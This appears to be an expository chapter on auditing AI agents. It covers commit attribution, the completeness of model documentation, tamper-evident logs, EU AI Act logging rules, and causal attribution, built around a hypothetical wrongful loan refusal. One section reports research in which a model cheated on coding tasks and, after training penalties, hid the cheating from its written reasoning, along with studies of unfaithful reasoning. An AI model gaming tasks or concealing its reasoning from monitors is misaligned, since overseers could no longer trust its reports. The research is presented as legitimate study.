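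A commit does not reliably show who wrote the code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that a coding agent may add itself as co-author, appear as the author, add a line such as "Generated by: Claude", or leave no sign of its involvement. Agents often write the commit message too, so a detailed message does not prove that a person thought about the change.

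A commit history can be misleading about who wrote the code. Language models generated all of the code in one mathematics project, but *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) reports that only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) carry an agent's name. The others appear under human accounts, with no indication that an AI was involved.

Software cannot reliably identify AI code that was left unmarked. For *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 open-source projects, removed the agents' signatures and trained detectors to find the agents' work. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. But agents had signed only about 6% of the commits in the test, so at most a third of the commits a detector flagged had originally carried an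 agent's signature. The rest were counted as human because they were unsigned, though some may also have been AI work. The detectors also relied more on message length and the size of the change than on the code. In a typical project, Claude Code's commit messages had 73 words and people's had 10, a difference that anyone could easily remove.

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that agents should record their involvement when they make a commit. Many agents can already do this, but Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its attribution off.

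Some open-source projects now have rules about disclosing AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that these rules commonly recommend naming the tool and describing how much it helped. One project distinguishes between fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written code. According to the paper, it is unclear whether contributors follow such rules.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page is stricter about responsibility. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code. A person has to add it, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An "Assisted-by" line originally named the tool and the model version. Brauner (2026) shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants*, a patch to the page, arguing that naming models gives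 companies free advertising and adds little or no useful information. The change does not affect who answers for the code, because a person still signs. But if one version of a model tended to drop identity checks, maintainers could no longer search for the commits it had helped to write.

Ostrand could adopt the kernel's rule and keep the instructions that its engineers gave the coding agent. If an engineer asked for a faster search and the agent removed the date of birth to speed it up, those instructions would explain the change better than the commit would. Records of the review would help too, especially the reviewer's comments, the edits that followed and the time between submission and approval.

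### How complete the documents are

Most of the evidence on completeness comes from public documentation, and it suggests that records often have large gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automated tool to turn the documentation of 97,940 models on Hugging Face into standard, machine-readable inventories. The model card section of these inventories was on average 19.5% complete. Datasets appeared in 39% of the inventories, technical limitations in 17% and safety risks in 10%. Almost all the inventories had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

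These figures probably make the documentation look worse than it is. The tool found no statement of intended use for any model, which suggests it missed some of what the developers wrote. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them and out-of-scope uses in about 60%, but only about 20% covered interpretability. Puhlfürß (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, also found that developers emphasise what their models can do and neglect explainability, user autonomy and fairness. An investigator could therefore often find performance figures, but would have more trouble finding out what the developers were worried about.

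Larger companies have not improved steadily either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave major AI developers an average of about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The index changed some criteria and added companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. None of these studies examined companies' private files, which may be better or worse.

### Paperwork, secrets and learned rules

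A complete file can still be poor evidence if the developer wrote it mainly to satisfy a regulator. A developer that checks its own documentation has a reason to describe the process it should have followed rather than the one it did. An inquiry should therefore give more weight to records that engineers made for their own use at the time, such as test results and arguments over a proposed change. Researchers are developing ways to generate model cards with language models, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). This could fill many gaps in documentation, but a language model cannot recover the reason for a decision if nobody recorded it.

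Trade secrets can block access to good records. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how a system had calculated a rental subsidy because the system belonged to a third party. They recommend that organisations secure a right to information from their suppliers when they buy a system. Publishing the source code is often unnecessary and may not be enough, according to earlier work by Kroll cited in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022). Ostrand could let an investigator run the agent on pairs of people with the same name without revealing the scoring formula.

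Learned behaviour is harder to explain from design records. Kroll observes that when developers leave the details of a rule to an AI system, the rule escapes the scrutiny engineers give to rules they write themselves. If a language model composes the agent's searches and leaves out the date of birth once in 1,000 times, no line of code specifies the omission. Design records can contain the training data, instructions and test error rate, but they may not explain any particular omission. Ostrand could still have written a few lines of ordinary code to block every search without a date of birth. Its records may show whether anyone suggested this and why the company decided against it.

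## Records made while a system runs

An inquiry into Moss's refusal needs the agent's log as well as Ostrand's design records. A log is a time-ordered record that a system makes automatically as it runs. Carmakers had to think about logs before banks did, because when a car that drives itself only part of the time crashes, people need to know whether the car or the driver was in control.

### Who was driving

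UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane. The driver can attend to something else but must take over when the car signals. Each car therefore needs a "data storage system for automated driving", which records whether the driver or the system was in control. It makes an entry when the driver switches the system on or off or overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating, and when the system signals the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry gives the date and the time to the second, and investigators must be able to tell which software the car was running. The data must survive a severe crash, and the manufacturer must protect them against tampering.

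Suppose investigators find three entries in a car's recorder: system on at 08:10:31, request to take over at 08:42:06, collision at 08:42:11. No override appears between the last two, so the car was still driving itself, and the driver had about five seconds to respond. The entries do not show why the car failed to brake. Such a recorder would have settled little after the Tempe crash, since everyone agreed that the Uber car had been driving itself.

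In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. Investigators could then find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and who was in charge. For Matthias's robot dog, the recording might show whether the camera had detected the child before the dog began to gallop. But it would contain only the internal states the designers had thought to store, and a learned gait may not involve any step that a person would recognise as a decision.

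Larkfield needs both kinds of record for the lending agent, because it has to know whether Pryce or the agent made the refusal and what information the agent was using at the time.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor wants to reach about an action and work back to what the log must contain. They write the verdict as

$$V=(s,\;c,\;\nu,\;r,\;\sigma),$$

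where $s$ is the action, $c$ the context in which it happened, $\nu$ the finding that it complied with a rule or violated it, $r$ the component or chain of components responsible, and $\sigma$ the protection on the record. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the system, which they call a dimension of auditability.

| Dimension | Part of the verdict | Auditor's question | What Moss's case requires |
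|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | $s$ | What happened? | The agent's query and the file that came back |
| Lifecycle coverage | $c$ | In what context? | Any failed searches, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | $\nu$ | Did it follow the rules? | Every field that the bank's rules depend on |
| Responsibility attribution | $r$ | Who was responsible? | The chain from the website to the credit database |
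| Evidence integrity | $\sigma$ | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

The first dimension has two measures. Coverage is the share of actions that a log includes, and fidelity is the average share it preserves of the fields needed to reconstruct each action. Both matter because a log can include every action and still be nearly useless. If reconstructing an action takes four fields (time, tool, input and result), a log with only the time and tool for each action has 100% coverage but 50% fidelity.

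Context could change the explanation of Moss's refusal. Perhaps the agent first searched with his date of birth, found nothing because his file had no date, and tried again with the name alone. A log that kept only the successful search would make it look as if the agent had simply left out the date of birth. Nian and colleagues find that agent tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as identifiable phases. They measure how much is missing as well as the number of missing phases, because one unrecorded phase in ten might contain a single step or a thousand.

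If somebody could have altered the log unnoticed, the other four dimensions are of little use. Nian and colleagues also argue that no sixth dimension is necessary. Timeliness, for example, comes under policy checkability, and privacy is a constraint on how a company collects evidence. The argument is a little circular, since a verdict with five parts will need five conditions, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof. They also treat interpretability as largely a matter of having enough fields. That seems doubtful, because Moss might not understand a log even if it contained every field.

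### One missing field

Suppose Larkfield also has a rule about approvals. The agent may refuse an applicant on its own if the income is too low, but a person must approve the refusal first if the reason is a past default. A good log of Moss's application might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Action | Input | Result | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Website opens application 4471 | Daniel Moss, born 3 May 1984; income | Passed to lending agent | Not needed |
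| 2 | 09:14:05 | Agent searches credit histories | "Daniel Moss" | File 20881: Daniel Moss, born 17 October 1979, two defaults | Not needed |
| 3 | 09:14:06 | Agent calls scoring tool | File 20881; income | Score 412, cut-off 500 | Not needed |
| 4 | 09:14:09 | Agent sends refusal letter | "Poor repayment history" | Delivered | Nobody |

An auditor could see in under a minute that the dates of birth differ. The log also shows that the bank broke its approval rule, because the refusal was due to a default and nobody approved it.

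Without the last column, the auditor can still see what the agent did and whose file it used, but cannot tell whether a person approved the refusal. Pryce may have clicked a button before the letter went out, or nobody may have looked. Compliance with the approval rule is then undecidable, however many entries about network traffic the log contains. Responsibility is also less clear, because Pryce would have more to explain if she had approved the refusal.

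Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that the rule $\pi$ requires, $S_\pi$ the steps that could supply them, and $\hat F(s_i;\mathcal L)$ the fields about step $s_i$ that an auditor can recover from the log $\mathcal L$. If there is at least one such step, then

$$\exists f\in F_\pi \text{ such that } f\notin \hat F(s_i;\mathcal L)\ \text{for every } s_i\in S_\pi \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\mathcal L)=\bot,$$

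where $\bot$ means undecidable. The proof is short. To decide the rule, the auditor needs every required field from somewhere among those steps. A field that is missing from each step is missing from all of them together.

The paper acknowledges that this is not a deep result, and taken literally it is slightly too strong. Under Requirement 31 in Ostrand's design records, both the name and the date of birth must match. If the agent had fetched the file of a Donald Moss, the auditor would know that it had broken the requirement even if the log contained no dates. A missing field makes a rule undecidable only when the verdict depends on that field, as it does with the approval.

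An auditor might also infer what the missing column would have shown. Only three seconds passed between the score and the letter, so probably nobody read the file and approved the refusal. That is good evidence against approval, but it relies on a judgement about how fast people read, which Larkfield could dispute. A recorded "nobody" would be much harder to dispute. It would also be clearer than a blank, which could mean either that nobody approved the refusal or that the system failed to record the approval.

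Larkfield should therefore list its rules before it designs the log, and check that the log will include every field needed to check them. An overall score is not enough, because a log with enough information to check nine out of ten rules would score 90% even if Moss's complaint were about the tenth. Nian and colleagues let each company set its own minimum scores and give no guidance on what they should be.

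A log can also record an approval as a series of events instead of a single field. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes a sample log, made up for illustration and not taken from a working business, for an agent that writes emails. The entries record who has to approve the email, at what point and through which channel, and then that person's request to change the date of an event. This is more informative than the approver's name alone because it shows that the person read the email closely enough to correct it.

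### Chaining and signing the entries

Larkfield controls its own log, so Moss could reasonably suspect that somebody edited it after he complained. Nian and colleagues grade protection against such edits from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, people can only add entries. Levels 2 and 3 use hashes and then signatures to make the log tamper-evident, so that others can detect a later change.

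A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different one. The widely used function SHA-256 produces codes of 64 characters, but the example below uses invented codes of four. Take the last three entries of Moss's log, $e_1$ for the search, $e_2$ for the score and $e_3$ for the letter:

1. The logger hashes the search entry: $h_1=H(e_1)=$ 7c1e.
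2. It joins that code to the score entry and hashes the two together: $h_2=H(e_2\,\|\,h_1)=$ 04b9.
3. It does the same with the letter entry: $h_3=H(e_3\,\|\,h_2)=$ e2d6.
4. It signs e2d6 with a secret key.

Suppose an employee later changes the search entry to "Daniel Moss, born 3 May 1984", so that the agent appears to have searched properly. The hash of that entry becomes a95f, which doesn't match the 7c1e that went into the next link. The employee could recalculate the whole chain, which would then be consistent and end in, say, 31c8. But the signature is for e2d6, and the employee can't sign 31c8 without the secret key.

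The codes also need to be long. A code of four hexadecimal characters has only 65,536 possible values, so a forger could keep rewording the false entry until it hashed to 7c1e. A 64-character code has about $10^{77}$ possible values, too many for anyone to find a match this way.

The protection depends on who holds the key. If Larkfield keeps it, a manager with access can rewrite the log and sign it again. The bank could also delete the last entry and sign the shorter chain, which would pass every check. It can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside, such as an auditor, because an altered log would not match the hash the auditor already has.

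Even a perfect chain does not prove that the log's entries were true when written or that the log is complete. If the agent's software had recorded "date of birth checked" without checking it, the chain would preserve the false entry. If the software had never recorded the agent's first, failed search, the chain would show no gap. An auditor can look for such problems only by comparing the log with other records, such as the credit database's own log of the searches it received.

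A signature on a log can reveal only changes made after the signing. If Larkfield signs an unprotected log on the day Moss complains, the signature is no evidence that the log was intact during the weeks before.

### How well the tools work

Nian and colleagues distinguish three stages for gathering evidence. A developer can inspect the code before release, a program can check and record each action as it happens, and an investigator can reconstruct events afterwards. They report results for one tool of each kind.

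The inspection tool, Agent Audit, scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The paper uses these security problems as a proxy for poor auditability, on the grounds that a system with basic security gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but an agent's security does not determine whether it keeps a detailed log. The total of 617 is also hard to interpret, because only 134 findings fell into the tool's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw, automated sorting dismissed 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false positives.

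The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each of an agent's tool calls. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds a signed and chained entry to the log. This took a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the agent's users would not notice the delay.

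Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, though a tool that missed 6% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping 48 in a row. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which is six of them. Moss's application involved three calls, for the search, the score and the letter. If Larkfield's calls resembled the ones in the test, 40,000 applications would produce

$$40{,}000\times 3\times 0.012=1{,}440$$

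false alarms. Someone who handles 100 applications a day would see three or four of them daily, which seems manageable.

The Aegis results are the paper's most convincing evidence, because they show that a company can keep detailed, protected logs without slowing its agent down. Aegis might not have helped Moss. A search by name is not an attack, so Aegis would have blocked it only if Larkfield had written a rule against searches without a date of birth. The log would at least have contained the full query and its result. Aegis is more reliable at recording which program made a call than which people and agents were further up the chain.

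The third tool is for when the text survives but the log is lost. As each agent writes, the tool slightly biases the agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With groups of four to six agents, the tool attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent.

When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the tool's accuracy dropped sharply. It identified the right agent in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. The paper calls this non-trivial, but guessing at random among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods did much worse than random guessing, which suggests that the measure requires more than naming the right agent. It would be unwise to rely on the tool in a dispute when identifiers are missing.

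This kind of recovery also requires someone to build in the signal before the agent writes anything. In Moss's case, the tool might show that the lending agent, not a helper, wrote the refusal letter. It could not recover the search query or show whether Pryce approved the refusal, because neither leaves a trace in the letter.

All three tools come from the same group of researchers, who recognise that independent tests would strengthen their case. They have not yet fully audited any working system, and they examined no commercial agents. They suggest that anyone releasing an agent publish an "Auditability Card" that answers six questions. Five correspond to the dimensions, and the sixth concerns what happens if the logs go missing. In their sample card for Aegis, they acknowledge that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

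### What the AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal directly with logs, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release and oversee its operation. The article does not list the fields that a log must contain for systems such as credit scoring. It applies to those systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

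Article 12 does list what logs must contain for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The second and third items are what an auditor would want to know about Moss's search, and the fourth is similar to the approval column. A lending agent also matches a person to a record, and a wrong match can cause harm, so its log arguably needs as much detail. Article 12 does not mention hash chains or signatures.

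Articles 19 and 26(6) require the developer and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Under a special rule, banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Larkfield might therefore have to keep its log for much longer than Ostrand.

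If Moss complained after eight months, Ostrand could lawfully have deleted its copy of the log, but it must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. An inquiry in the third year could therefore find the signed test reports for version 2.3 but no developer's log of any decision that version made. The words "under their control" leave another gap. If an outside company ran the search service between the agent and the credit database, its log might be outside both Larkfield's and Ostrand's control.

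A technical standard should eventually provide much of the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, went out to national members for comment in May 2026. It covers choosing which events to log, storage and retention, and protection and privacy. VDE, a German technical association, says the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its data or performance, from changes in its users or environment.

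The draft European standard relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content. Smith notes in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that neither document was final in June, though the international one had reached its last draft stage. Once the EU formally recognises a European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the act.

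The EU recognised a quality management standard in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), but it does not cover logging. The logging standard might be approved faster than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure under which AI standards can skip the final vote if the first round of comments is favourable. The committee would then address those comments in the next version, so the first could still contain a weakness that someone had already pointed out. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a legally non-binding guide to record-keeping.

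### Cost and privacy

Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for a bank. If the full record of an application took up 200 kilobytes, 40,000 applications would need 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Deciding what to record, protecting the records and having someone read them cost more than storing them.

Privacy is a harder problem. The second entry in Moss's log contains another man's date of birth and his two defaults. Giving Moss the whole log would disclose a stranger's credit history to him, but if Larkfield had kept no details of the file the agent used, nobody could show that it was the wrong one.

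Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, or storing hashes in place of the data, but do not establish which of these methods keeps enough detail for an audit. For this search, it would probably be enough to record the query, the file number, and whether each of the two identifying details matched. Moss could see "name: yes; date of birth: no" without learning anything else about the other man, and an authorised auditor could use the number to look up the file. The credit database would have to keep old versions of its files for this to work.

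Hashing a piece of personal data does not necessarily hide it. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone could hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matches the log. Larkfield would need to add a secret random number to each date before hashing it.

Deletion also conflicts with chaining, because removing an entry breaks the links after it. One solution is to store the personal details separately and put in the chain only a hash of each person's details combined with a random number. When the law requires the bank to erase someone's details, it can delete the details and the random number. The chain remains valid, and the hash no longer reveals anything about the person.

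The log would also contain information about Pryce. The times at which she opens and closes files could show that she had 30 seconds for each one, which would help her if the bank tried to blame her. But her manager could use the same data to press her to work faster. Larkfield could reduce this risk by letting only people investigating a complaint see these times.

### Whether written reasoning is good evidence

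Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and Cheng and colleagues want companies to store that reasoning with the agent's actions. A line such as "No file with this date of birth, so I will search by name" would be very valuable to Moss's inquiry. But a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at the cases where a model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The hint had evidently caused the switch, so an honest account should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, though both models are well behind today's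 best.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ordinary questions without hints. The researchers asked, for example, whether one thing was larger than another, and separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and produced an argument each time. Unfaithful patterns of this kind appeared in 13% of question pairs for the small model GPT-4o-mini, but in 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on the first test and very well on this one. The 25% figure from the first test is not a general rate of honesty, because that test singled out cases where the model had a reason it might withhold or might not have detected.

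Written reasoning can still reveal things that the actions do not. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first one's reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning that mentioned cheating. After enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Ostrand could cause the same problem by training its agent to produce reasoning that auditors liked, so the design records should show whether it did.

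*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026) is somewhat reassuring about deliberate deception. The researchers gave models constraints on their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% when the constraint applied to its final answer. A model with so little control over its reasoning would find it hard to fake that reasoning, though newer models may have more control. The result is less reassuring about causes that never appear in a model's written reasoning.

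Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Dropping a date of birth from a search is easy, so the agent's written reasoning may well not mention it. Some vendors also give customers only a summary of the reasoning. If Larkfield's vendor did this, Larkfield could not store the original.

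The agent's reasoning is still better evidence than the confession Crane got from his coding agent at PocketOS, because it dates from before the action. An auditor can use it to decide what to check. To find out whether a stated reason made any difference, someone would have to run the agent again without that reason. A stated fact is easier to check. If the agent wrote that the dates of birth matched, but the query and the returned file show that they did not, the auditor should rely on the query and the file.

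## Finding which step caused the outcome

The log of Moss's application shows that the agent searched by name, received another man's file, scored it and sent a refusal. The order of these steps does not show which one caused the refusal. Under the usual counterfactual test, a step caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Moss has never missed a payment, so he would presumably have got the loan if the agent had retrieved his own file, which makes retrieving the wrong file a cause of the refusal.

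Many other causes also pass this test. Moss would have avoided the refusal if he had applied to another bank, if Larkfield had required a second check, or if Pryce had opened the file and noticed the dates. The test does not rank these causes, and it fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own.

### Two errors that would each have been enough

Suppose Larkfield's website had also dropped a digit from Moss's income, leaving a figure so low that the agent would have refused him whatever his credit history. If just one error had been corrected, the agent would still have refused him, either for the low income or for the other man's defaults. Neither error passes the test, so nothing seems to have caused the refusal.

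Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it. Their solution, which builds on earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl, is to apply the test in slightly altered circumstances. The wrong file counts as a cause because the refusal would have depended on it if the income had been right. They then define a cause's degree of responsibility as

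$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In the loan example, one other fact would have to change, so each error has a degree of 1/2.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so $k=0$ and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one of the remaining supporters could change the result, so $k=5$ and each voter's degree is 1/6. By the same method, each of the three Larkfield managers who voted unanimously to launch the agent without a second check has a degree of 1/2.

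Each number measures how close an act came to settling the outcome alone, not its share of a total. In the 6–5 election, six people each have a degree of 1, so it would be a mistake to divide compensation in proportion to these numbers. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also point out that the only supporter in a 1–0 vote gets the same degree as each of the hundred supporters in a 100–99 vote, though each of those hundred might reasonably feel less responsible.

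The degree of responsibility also depends on how the investigator models the events. Suppose Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have hit a moment later. Suzy's degree is 1 if the model allows a situation in which she doesn't throw and Billy misses, but 1/2 if the investigator rules that situation out because Billy never misses. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later version of the theory, also makes her degree depend on which situations the model allows. An investigator who reports a degree of responsibility therefore has to report these assumptions too.

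### Repeating one step

Nobody can rerun an election to see what one vote did, but an investigator may be able to rerun an agent. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works out what this could show, using an artificial chain of four steps that each have two possible results, 0 or 1. Applied to the lending agent, the chain might be:

1. The agent chooses one of two typefaces for its messages. This has no effect on the loan.
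2. The agent retrieves a file. The result $r$ is 1 for the other man's file and 0 for Moss's own.
3. The agent chooses one of two greetings. This has no effect on the loan either.
4. The agent calls a tool that enters a recommendation. The result $c$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

The first three steps are like coin tosses. The fourth usually follows the file: with probability $q$, the agent recommends refusal if it has the other man's file and approval if it has Moss's. Otherwise it does the reverse. The outcome is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the decision goes against Moss:

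$$y = w\,r+(1-w)\,c.$$

Mahale sets $q=0.9$ and $w=0.5$, so the file and the recommendation count equally. The recommendation follows the file if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.9. In the run under investigation, the number was 0.77. The agent retrieved the wrong file and recommended refusal, so $y=1$.

The investigator now repeats one step many times and compares the average outcome with the actual outcome of 1. The answer depends on what happens to the later steps:

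- For the *marginal effect*, the agent takes every later step afresh, with new random numbers.
- For the *effect with the original randomness fixed*, the agent takes the later steps again, but with the random numbers from the original run. A later step then changes only if it depends on the one that the investigator repeated.
- For the *direct effect*, the investigator forces every later step to come out exactly as it did before.

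If every step after the choice of typeface is run afresh, the agent retrieves Moss's own file half the time. $r$, $c$ and the outcome then each average 0.5, so the typeface has a marginal effect of $0.5-1=-0.50$. Repeating the retrieval gives the same result, so by this measure the typeface matters as much as the file. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more repetitions would not separate them.

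Fixing the randomness separates the effects of the two steps. If the investigator repeats the choice of typeface, the agent retrieves the same file as before and the outcome doesn't change, so the effect is 0. If the investigator repeats the retrieval, the agent gets Moss's own file half the time. Since 0.77 is below 0.9, the recommendation follows the file, and the outcome is 0. The other half of the time the outcome is 1, so the average is 0.5 and the effect is −0.50.

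Measuring the direct effect of the retrieval means holding the recommendation at refusal. The outcome is then 1 with the wrong file and 0.5 with the right one, an average of 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 of the retrieval's effect comes from its influence on the recommendation.

| Step | Marginal effect | Effect with randomness fixed | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Typeface (inert) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
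| 2. Retrieval (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. Greeting (inert) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Recommendation (executing tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

### Why a zero can mislead

An inert step always has an effect of 0 when the randomness is fixed, but a step that did something can also have an effect of 0.

In about one run in ten, the random number is 0.9 or higher and the recommendation goes against the file. If the agent has the wrong file, it recommends approval, and $y=0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$. If it has the right file, it recommends refusal, and $y=0.5\times0+0.5\times1=0.5$. The file influences the outcome in two ways that cancel out, so the retrieval has an effect of 0 with the randomness fixed. Its marginal effect is also 0. But if the agent retrieved the wrong file on such a run, the direct effect is still −0.25.

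Exact cancellation requires $w$ to be one half, and in Mahale's simulations it never happened at any other value. Few real systems will be that finely balanced, but near-cancellation could still mislead someone. If $w$ were 0.6, the effect of the retrieval on such a run would be −0.10, a third of its direct effect of −0.30.

More important for Moss, a step can also show an effect of 0 because it comes out the same way every time it is repeated. If Ostrand programmed the agent to search by name alone, every repetition might return the same wrong file, and the search would show an effect of 0 even though it was the step that went wrong. Mahale therefore recommends reading each zero alongside how often repetition changed the step. If it never did, the investigator has measured nothing and should force a search that includes the date of birth. The version of the agent that leaves out the date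 once in 1,000 searches would be easier to diagnose, because repeating its search would nearly always produce the right file and an approval.

Two correct calculations can identify different steps as the cause. Mahale compares two rules for choosing the step. The first selects the step with the largest effect when the randomness is fixed. The second, from earlier work by Jaineet Shah, selects the last step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, and is meant to find the point at which the outcome became inevitable. Over 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule selected the recommendation every time, while the first rule selected the retrieval in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule identifies the step that committed the agent to a refusal and the first rule identifies the step that most affected the outcome. If Larkfield reports a cause to a regulator, it should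 explain which of the two it means.

### What the log needs for a rerun

A log with full queries, results and approvals is enough to reconstruct Moss's refusal but not to rerun it. Mahale lists twelve requirements for the records. These matter most for repeating a single step:

- The log needs the key that generated each random number. The key should depend only on the run, the step and the number of the repetition, so that changing an early step leaves the later random numbers alone. This costs nothing if the designers plan for it, but nobody can add it afterwards.
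- It needs the exact version of the model, the software and the hardware. Switching off a model's randomness is not enough. In an experiment that Mahale cites, a model with this setting gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, because its calculations varied with the load on the server.
- It needs the contents of outside databases as the agent read them. If someone has since corrected a credit file, a rerun with the new file tests a different situation.
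- The records must show which tools are safe to use again. A rerun should not send Moss a second refusal.
- A fixed rule without an AI model in it must determine the outcome. Otherwise the outcome would vary between repetitions for reasons unrelated to the step under investigation.

With a language model, a different retrieval also changes the text the model reads, so the same random number may select a different word. In simulations with made-up probabilities and up to 100,000 possible words, simply reusing the random number selected the same word as little as 0.4% of the time, compared with 82% for the best possible method. But that method requires the original probabilities of the candidate words, which take more storage than anything else on the list.

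The EU's AI Act does not require records this detailed. Mahale also planned to test whether the signals in ordinary monitoring tools, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, point to the steps that caused a decision. Mahale did not run that experiment because it needed a live system making regulated decisions and none was available. The method is therefore sound on artificial chains but untested on a working lending agent.

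### Asking a language model to read the log

Reruns are demanding, so many researchers have instead tried giving the log to a language model and asking where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When to test this approach. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. They were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

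The formal definition assumes that after the correction, the later steps are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Suppose again that the website dropped a digit from Moss's income before the agent retrieved the wrong file. Taken literally, the definition makes the income error the decisive step, because it assumes that the agent would then retrieve the right file. In fact, correcting the income alone would not have got Moss the loan.

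Zhang and colleagues tried three methods with the model GPT-4o. It identified the responsible agent best when it read the whole log at once, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, but accuracy averaged only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guesses.

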